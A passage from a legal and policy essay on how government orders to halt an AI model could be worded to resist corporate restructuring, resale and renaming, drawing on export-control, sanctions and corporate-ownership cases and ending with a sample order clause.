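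Commerce avoided that mistake by naming both. But the published wording doesn't define the models by their weights or mention renamed, retrained or modified versions. The phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could cover anything sold under those brands. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter also used the fuller names "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Including the number suggests that it matters.

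Anthropic interpreted the directive narrowly. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue, even though some customers already had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the brand name would have covered.

AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 81 days after the letter. Commerce had lifted the restrictions by then, so nobody had to decide whether they covered the new version. If they had still been in force, a developer less cautious than Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5.1 was a different model and so was not covered.

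A product can also change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That change made the model safer, but a developer could also weaken a model's safeguards without renaming it. An order that allows a model back should therefore specify the safeguards as well as the name.

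### The list of permitted users

Commerce relaxed the restrictions in two steps.

| Letter | Addressed to | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| June 26 | Tom Brown, chief compute officer | No change | No licence needed for organisations in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own |
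| June 30 | Tom Brown | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex to the second letter covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. An American institution whose staff were all Americans in the United States had never needed a licence. The annex still helped, because most large institutions employ some foreigners and Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everybody.

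As a result, for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the version with stronger safeguards.

A list of permitted users avoids the Entity List's problem with new subsidiaries because it excludes new companies by default. Under the June 26 letter, a new company that employed foreigners had no access unless Commerce added it. If a halt order allowed only listed hospitals to use Finch, Alder AI would gain nothing by registering another customer.

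Anyone the officials haven't considered yet has to wait for access. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and ordinary customers did not know when they would get the models back. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It is unclear from the published passages whether an institution's subsidiaries or contractors could use its place on the list. An annex to a halt order should give each user's registration number and state whether its affiliates are covered.

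The June 30 letter ended the licence requirement after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that the letter attributed to Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm, objected that the letter included no criteria for reimposing it and no promise of a hearing, and that customers had received no notice at any stage.

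### Is remote use an export?

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

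The second provision is a strange basis for a rule that also covered foreign civilians, such as a Canadian nurse. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner.

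On June 18, four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same statute. Representative Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced his own shutdown bill the following month. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

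The larger dispute is about what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers of the company or its host when a customer abroad queries the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

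A model's answers could fall under export control if they contained information "necessary" to develop or use an item already controlled, such as certain hacking tools. Instructions for building such a tool might well qualify, but a cooking recipe would not. The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items they would help people build.

Access is the broadest theory, and the letter depended on it for its effect on ordinary users. The Harvard Law Review essay gives several reasons to doubt it:

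- BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it.
- BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.
- The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. A customer who could reproduce much of a model this way would have received something close to the technology. But this argument supports limits on suspicious bulk use better than it supports a ban on asking even a single question, and the comparison with object code counts against the argument.

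The House also acted as if BIS lacked the power when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, and even the November 2026 rule on remote access works by licensing chips. Commerce's claim over foreign employees who handle weights therefore looks fairly strong and its claim over customers weak.

A court could have tested this after a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had built its legal platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so the government can argue that nothing is left to decide, but Legion can answer that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them. No ruling seems to have been reported. In August, senators were still asking the administration which legal powers it meant to use for such restrictions (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate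 AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### How far sanctions and export law reach an American developer

Export law can bind an American developer, because it regulates exporters and most of them are American. But it controls only transfers to foreigners. Even if Commerce had won every argument about remote use, its June letter would not have stopped an American in Ohio from using Fable 5 or Anthropic from training a successor with American staff.

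An OFAC freeze can cut a company off from its bank and suppliers at once, and OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. But the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), is aimed at foreign threats, and it allows officials to freeze property only if a foreign country or national has an interest in it. If Americans owned all of Alder AI, officials would struggle to find such an interest in its servers. If a foreign investor held a few shares, officials might have an argument for a freeze, but it would be weak.

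IEEPA also has an exception that export law lacks. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall within this exception. The argument is easier to accept for a written answer than for a model that can break into a computer, but a court would have to decide what the exception covers.

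The powers behind the Kaspersky ban do not fit an American developer either, because they cover technology that enters the country from foreign adversaries. A drafter who wants to halt a domestic model would do better to ask Congress for a new power than to stretch any of these laws to cover it.

### The Pentagon's designation of the company

Three months before the June letter, the Pentagon acted against Anthropic by name. The company had refused to authorise the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On March 4 the Pentagon notified it that its products were a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, began removing Claude from its systems,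 and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

Because the designation named the company, it covered new versions without any new paperwork, including Fable 5 on the day of its release. But it only limited what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy, so it did not stop Anthropic from offering the model to hundreds of millions of other people.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against one designation, as Lawfare noted in its coverage of a later hearing. In August the same court ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

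The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one, holding that the Secretary had stayed within the statute and the Constitution. On October 13 Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

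The rulings don't conflict, since they concern different statutes, but they leave the constitutional question open. A company named in an order can argue that officials are punishing it for what it said. Naming a model instead might weaken that argument if officials can show that the model is unusually dangerous.

Commerce had difficulty showing this in June. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon report described Fable 5 finding. It also reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic's tests were sound, a rule based on that ability would have covered much of the industry, but Commerce applied its restriction to two names from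 one company.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

OFAC had already tried to sanction software. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List, along with its website and dozens of Ethereum addresses. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

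The addresses were excellent identifiers. A smart contract's address doesn't change, so a company could block it with a simple filter. GitHub removed the project's code, and several firms that connect users to Ethereum stopped serving the listed addresses. But the contracts kept running, because no company hosted them and their developers had given up the power to alter them.

The listing also affected people who had done nothing themselves. Pranksters sent small sums through Tornado Cash to celebrities' public wallets, and the recipients could not refuse them. OFAC had to explain that it would not prioritize enforcement against such recipients.

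In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a suit brought by six users, the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not block Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. IEEPA lets the government freeze foreign "property", which the court took to mean something a person can own. It found that nobody could own these contracts, because nobody could alter them, delete them or stop others from using them. The court also rejected the Treasury's fallback arguments that the programs were contracts in the legal sense, or services. It left Congress to decide whether the law should cover such software.

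The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025, but kept one of its founders, Roman Semenov, on it under his own name. The following month a federal judge in Texas ruled that the designation of Tornado Cash had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The decision would not protect most AI models. Alder AI owns Finch's weights, can change them and can lock customers out, so Finch looks like ordinary property. Weights that anyone can download are more like the smart contracts, because nobody can recall every copy. But each copy still sits on a machine whose owner can delete it, which was not true of the smart contracts. A law that forbade people to run the model would also avoid the question of ownership, because it would regulate conduct rather than property.

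Identification would be harder than it was for OFAC. A drafter could name published weights by their hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so anyone could evade an order that relied on the hash alone. Officials would need to show that a suspect model came from the original by comparing the two.

### Naming the data centre

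A drafter can also name the place where a model runs. In September 2026 the British government rejected an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres or the AI systems inside them.

An order to shut down a whole data centre requires very little information. Officials don't need to know which company holds the contract or what the model is called, and the operator can comply without knowing what its customers' machines are doing. If Alder AI had moved Finch to a new company the night before, the order would still work, provided the machines stayed in the same building. But every other customer there would lose its service too, which could be worse than the original danger if one of them were a hospital or a bank.

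An order to shut down a single system would spare those customers, but it would have to identify the customer or the equipment. Officials would therefore again need to know about any recent transfer between Alder's companies.

Naming a data centre is also a poor way to halt a model that is already on sale. AWS had to withdraw Fable 5 in all its regions, and closing one data centre would have left the model available from others. A British minister could not order an Irish or American data centre to stop serving customers in Britain. An order naming a data centre would suit a large training run better, because moving the chips would take far longer than signing a new contract.

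## Testing the wording on an AI developer that restructures or uses resellers

An order that names a model or a data centre has different gaps from one that names a company. To compare them, it helps to try the same evasions against each wording. The invented Alder group can serve for this once it has a parent, a host, a reseller and some ownership figures:

- Alder Holdings, Inc. is the parent. Its founders own 40 percent, the cloud company Cobalt owns 15 percent, and many small investors own the rest.
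- Alder AI, Inc. employs the researchers and sells access to Finch. Alder Holdings owns all of it.
- Alder Compute LLC holds Finch's weights and rents chips from Cobalt. Alder Holdings owns 80 percent and a pension fund owns 20 percent.
- Larkspur, an independent reseller, runs its own licensed copy of Finch for its customers.

Suppose a halt order names all three Alder companies and gives their registration numbers. The group and its business partners could respond in seven ways:

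1. Renaming: Alder Compute becomes Hazel Compute.
2. New subsidiary: Alder Holdings forms Birch Systems, which it wholly owns, and moves Finch's weights and cloud contract there.
3. Selling down: Alder Holdings sells 51 percent of Birch to unconnected investors but keeps the right to choose its managers.
4. Management buyout: the managers who run Finch buy all of Birch's shares.
5. Asset sale: Alder sells the weights and customer contracts at a fair price to Maple, an established competitor.
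6. Buying through a reseller: Cobalt cuts Alder off, and Alder pays a broker to rent chips from another host.
7. Another brand: Larkspur offers Finch as "Linnet".

In the table, "yes" means that the wording, used alone, would apply to the company the move brings in, such as Birch, Maple or the broker. The duty on suppliers forbids hosts and resellers to deal with Alder or resell its model, and requires them to identify the real user. The named product wording bans anyone from running or offering Finch.

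| Move | Named list | 50 percent ownership | Control | Same ultimate parent | Successor clause | Duty on suppliers | Named product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| New subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | If they learn of the link | Yes |
| Selling down to 49 percent | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | Likely | If they learn of the link | Yes |
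| Management buyout | No | No | Only if Alder still gives orders | No | Likely | No | Yes |
| Asset sale | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Buying through a reseller | No | No | No | No | No | If they learn of the link | Yes |
| Another brand | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on the definition |

### How the earlier cases explain the results

Renaming is the easiest move to deal with. Alder Compute keeps its registration number, the kind of identifier listed in Rusal's OFAC entry, so officials and suppliers can still recognise it. No shares change hands and the model is the same, so the results of the other tests don't change.

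A list of named companies would not cover Birch until Birch was added. BIS had this problem with Megaspeed, whose subsidiaries it had to list one by one. The 50 Percent Rule, Britain's control test and an ultimate-parent test would all cover Birch automatically. The November chip rule uses an ultimate-parent test to cover Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. A court would probably treat Birch as a "disguised continuance" of Alder under *Regal Knitwear*. A new host would be in the same position as an exporter under BIS's Red Flag 29, who has to investigate after learning of a link but may never learn of one.

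The ownership test covers Birch only because the order names Alder Holdings. If officials had named only Alder AI, the test would not cover Birch, which is Alder AI's sister company.

A 49 percent stake is too small to meet the ownership test, just as ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake in the TikTok joint venture fell below the TikTok law's threshold. The control test still applies because Alder Holdings chooses Birch's managers. The En+ settlement limited Deripaska's power over the board to address the same kind of control. The ultimate-parent test depends on whether "parent" means the majority owner or whoever controls the company. The successor clause probably still applies under *Regal Knitwear*, since the staff, model and customers are the same.

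After the buyout, Alder has no shares in Birch and doesn't need to give it instructions. A control test would apply only if Alder secretly stayed involved, as OFAC found Kerimov had done through his nephew. The duty on suppliers wouldn't apply either, because Birch now rents chips for itself. Officials could close this gap by also naming the managers, as OFAC did with Aeza's owners. An ownership test would then cover any company the managers bought.

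Maple is even harder to bind, because it has never had any connection with Alder. *Golden State* might bind it, but whether that case applies outside labour law is uncertain. Only a ban on the product clearly covers Maple, as the Kaspersky ban covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky code.

The broker resembles Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. A broker and its client need not share any owners, so tests of ownership and control can't be relied on to link them. As under the chip rule, the host has to refuse only if it learns who the chips are for. A ban on running Finch applies to the host regardless of who signed the contract, although the host may not know which model is on its machines.

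Larkspur's new brand doesn't affect a duty on resellers like the one in the Kaspersky ban. A product ban that names only "Finch" might not cover the new brand, because Larkspur could argue that Linnet is a different product. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic left it similarly unclear whether renamed models were covered.

The named product is the only wording without a "no" in its column, but the moves tested favour it because none of them changes Finch. A ban on Finch would not cover a new model that Alder's researchers trained with the same dangerous abilities, whereas an order against the Alder companies could. An order therefore needs to name both the model and the people who know how to make another.

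### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

A 50 percent rule would leave out Cobalt, which owns only 15 percent of Alder Holdings. The filings and accounts of real developers suggest that this is typical. The rule covers a developer's subsidiaries but seldom connects the developer to its investors or cloud partners.

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC (金融界, *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has 26 percent and appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). The Japanese investment group SoftBank has about 13 percent (新浪网, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). SoftBank invested $30 billion during 2026, so the older percentages may now be slightly too high.

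An order that named OpenAI Group and used a 50 percent rule would cover its majority-owned subsidiaries but none of these three owners. Naming only the Foundation would not cover OpenAI Group, because the Foundation's stake is 26 percent, but naming both the Foundation and Microsoft would, because their combined stake is 53 percent. Under a control test, naming the Foundation alone would be enough, because it appoints OpenAI Group's board.

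Microsoft matters to a halt order mainly because it can use and sell OpenAI's models, not because it owns shares in OpenAI. The 2025 agreement preserved its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its exclusive position in offering OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Prior (2026) reported that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. To stop Microsoft from running a copy of a model, an order would need to impose a duty on suppliers or ban the model itself.

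Anthropic separates ownership from control even more sharply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported that Amazon would own 14.6 percent after the November listing and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two other holders that have power but no economic stake:

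- The seven co-founders formed a company, the Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors.

A 50 percent ownership rule would probably not link Anthropic to any of its owners. Britain's control test might cover both the party that holds most of the votes and the party that can appoint most of the board. A drafter who uses a control test should decide in advance whether the order binds both.

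The rule is more useful for companies below the parent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary, not Anthropic itself, owes the chip company Broadcom the fees for leased equipment. An order that named only Anthropic, PBC could miss that subsidiary. The IPO filing lists subsidiaries, which would save officials some work, though American rules let companies leave out minor ones.

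The filing's front page gives Anthropic's address as a numbered "PMB" in San Francisco. PMB usually stands for private mailbox, so the address would not help anyone find the servers. The page also gives a federal tax number, which is a more useful identifier because it normally stays the same when a company changes its name.

Anthropic's closest links to Amazon and Google are contracts. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In those sales, the cloud company bills the customer and passes on the payment after taking a fee, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains. If a halt order named only Anthropic,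 closing those customers' accounts would depend on the cloud companies' cooperation.

SpaceX is a better case for an ownership test. It acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). In August it bought Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. An order that named SpaceX and used a 50 percent rule would cover both businesses.

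By early December SpaceX had renamed the tool (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, 2026), so an order against "Cursor" would have had an outdated name within four months of the purchase. An order that identified Anysphere by its registration number would still work. Cursor had also partnered with SpaceX's AI business on training models in April, before the purchase (Cursor, 2026), so an ownership test applied in June would have missed the connection.

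SpaceX's merger with xAI also changed the result of an ultimate-parent test. Before February, Elon Musk controlled both companies but neither owned the other, so a test based on parent companies would not have linked them. It would now link xAI, Anysphere and SpaceX.

Musk is a real example of the 49 percent problem. He held 48.4 percent of SpaceX on June 30 and more than 82 percent of the votes, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). If an order named Musk and used a 50 percent rule, it would miss SpaceX and both AI businesses. A control test would cover them, but it would also cover SpaceX's rockets and its Starlink internet service, so the order would have to say that it applied only to AI systems.

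Even that limit might not be narrow enough. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX also had a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. An order to switch off all of SpaceX's AI computers would also cut off part of the computing power of Anthropic, a competitor.

These figures also depend on what counts as a share. Musk's 48.4 percent includes 350 million shares he could obtain by exercising options, and without them his stake would be about 47 percent. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would rise to 23.6 percent if it converted all its notes, which are loans that can become shares. The OpenAI Foundation held rights to more OpenAI shares, worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A halt order with an ownership threshold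 should state whether options, notes and similar rights count towards it.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem for long. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) argues that large technology companies have kept their stakes below a controlling level only because control would raise red flags. That is a guess about motives, but investors who already plan around one limit could plan around another. A 10 percent threshold would link Anthropic to Amazon and Google today. If the test ran in both directions, it would also make every other business in which Amazon or Google owned at least 10 percent look connected to Anthropic.

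### The costs of broad wording

Broader wording covers more evasions, but it also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Sanctions offer some evidence of how often this happens.

Searching by name alone produces many false matches. In the Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had compared people's first and last names with the SDN List without checking their dates of birth. The case covered 8,185 people whose credit files carried warnings as a result, and the agency had sent 1,853 of their reports to businesses during seven months of 2011. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, after seeing the warning. A host that searched its customer list for "Alder" could similarly mistake a law firm or a school for the developer. Registration numbers would prevent most of these errors, but they wouldn't identify a customer that has hidden its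 link to the developer.

Firms also refuse or delay lawful customers because a mistake could be expensive. Charity & Security Network (2017), which represents nonprofits, found in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banking services, with delayed transfers more common than closed accounts. Sanctions were only part of the reason, since banks also have to watch for money laundering and terrorist finance. But a host facing a penalty of $20 million a day would have a similar motive to refuse any customer it wasn't sure about.

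The June letter to Anthropic had the same effect on a much larger scale, because Americans lost access along with the foreign users it covered.

Tracing owners takes time even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2022 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network estimated that reporting a company's own owners under its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* would take 90 minutes for a company with a simple structure and 650 minutes for a complex one. A host investigating a customer from outside would probably need longer. Even at 90 minutes each, checking 10,000 business customers would take 15,000 hours, which is more than seven people working full time for a year.

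A host could save time by checking only its largest customers. That might be enough for an order against a large training run, but not for an order to stop running Finch. It seems more sensible to require a full check only when the host has reason to be suspicious, such as when a new customer's administrators used to work for Alder.

### A sample target clause

The clause below assumes that Congress has given an agency the power to issue it.

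> 1. The companies listed with their registration numbers in Annex A must stop running, training and offering the covered model.
> 2. The same duty applies to any company that an Annex A company controls, or that shares its ultimate parent.
> 3. It also applies to anyone who acquired the covered model's weights in the 90 days before this order, or acquires them later.
> 4. The covered model is the one Annex B describes, under any name, and any model made from its weights.
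> 5. Nobody who knows of this order may offer the covered model or knowingly provide computing power for it.
> 6. A supplier with reason to suspect that a customer is acting for an Annex A company must identify the real user before supplying that customer. Otherwise the supplier may rely on Annex A and a 50 percent ownership test.
> 7. A company outside Annex A is liable only for what it does after it learns of this order.
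> 8. Any company may ask the agency to remove it from Annex A or to rule that this order does not apply to it. The agency must reply within ten days, with reasons, and the company may appeal to a court.

The table takes the main phrases in turn.

| Phrase | Evasion it answers | Objection it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "registration numbers" | Renaming | An error in the annex could stop the wrong company, as Arrow's case showed |
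| "controls" | Selling down to 49 percent | Control is hard to define, and after *Mints* it might cover companies with no shares or directors in common |
| "same ultimate parent" | A new subsidiary, or a sister company that officials missed | It binds companies that have never worked on the model |
| "anyone who acquired" | A management buyout or a sale to a competitor | An honest buyer loses the use of something it paid for |
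| "under any name" and "made from its weights" | Another brand, or a retrained version such as Wren | Officials may need experts to prove where a model came from |
| "Nobody who knows" | Buying through a broker, or selling through a reseller | Suppliers may refuse lawful customers to be safe |
| "must find out" | A customer that hides the real user | Checks take hours and may still fail |
| "may rely on" | None, since this phrase limits the cost of checking | Alder could keep 49 percent of a company that no host suspects |
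| "after it learns of this order" | None, since this phrase gives fair notice | A company may pretend that it never heard |
| "remove it" and "appeal" | None, since this phrase corrects mistakes | An evader could use the procedure to gain time |

The objection to the ultimate-parent test is weaker here than it would be in a sanctions order, because the clause forbids only work on the covered model. A sister company that makes rockets or runs a satellite network can continue its business. A freeze on the whole group would be much harder to justify.

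Sending the order directly to hosts and resellers would make it harder for them to pretend they didn't know about it. The agency should also keep the order in force while it considers a request for removal, so that an evader gains nothing by asking. This would be hard on a reseller that the agency had named by mistake, so the agency could let such a reseller keep serving a short list of existing customers in the meantime, unless the model was too dangerous to run at all.

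The words "made from its weights" do not cover models distilled from Finch's answers. Adding "or trained on its answers" would cover them, but it could also cover models whose developers had used a handful of those answers, perhaps without knowing where they came from. A drafter who wanted to include distillation would need to set a minimum amount of copying, and officials would then have to prove that a developer had exceeded it.
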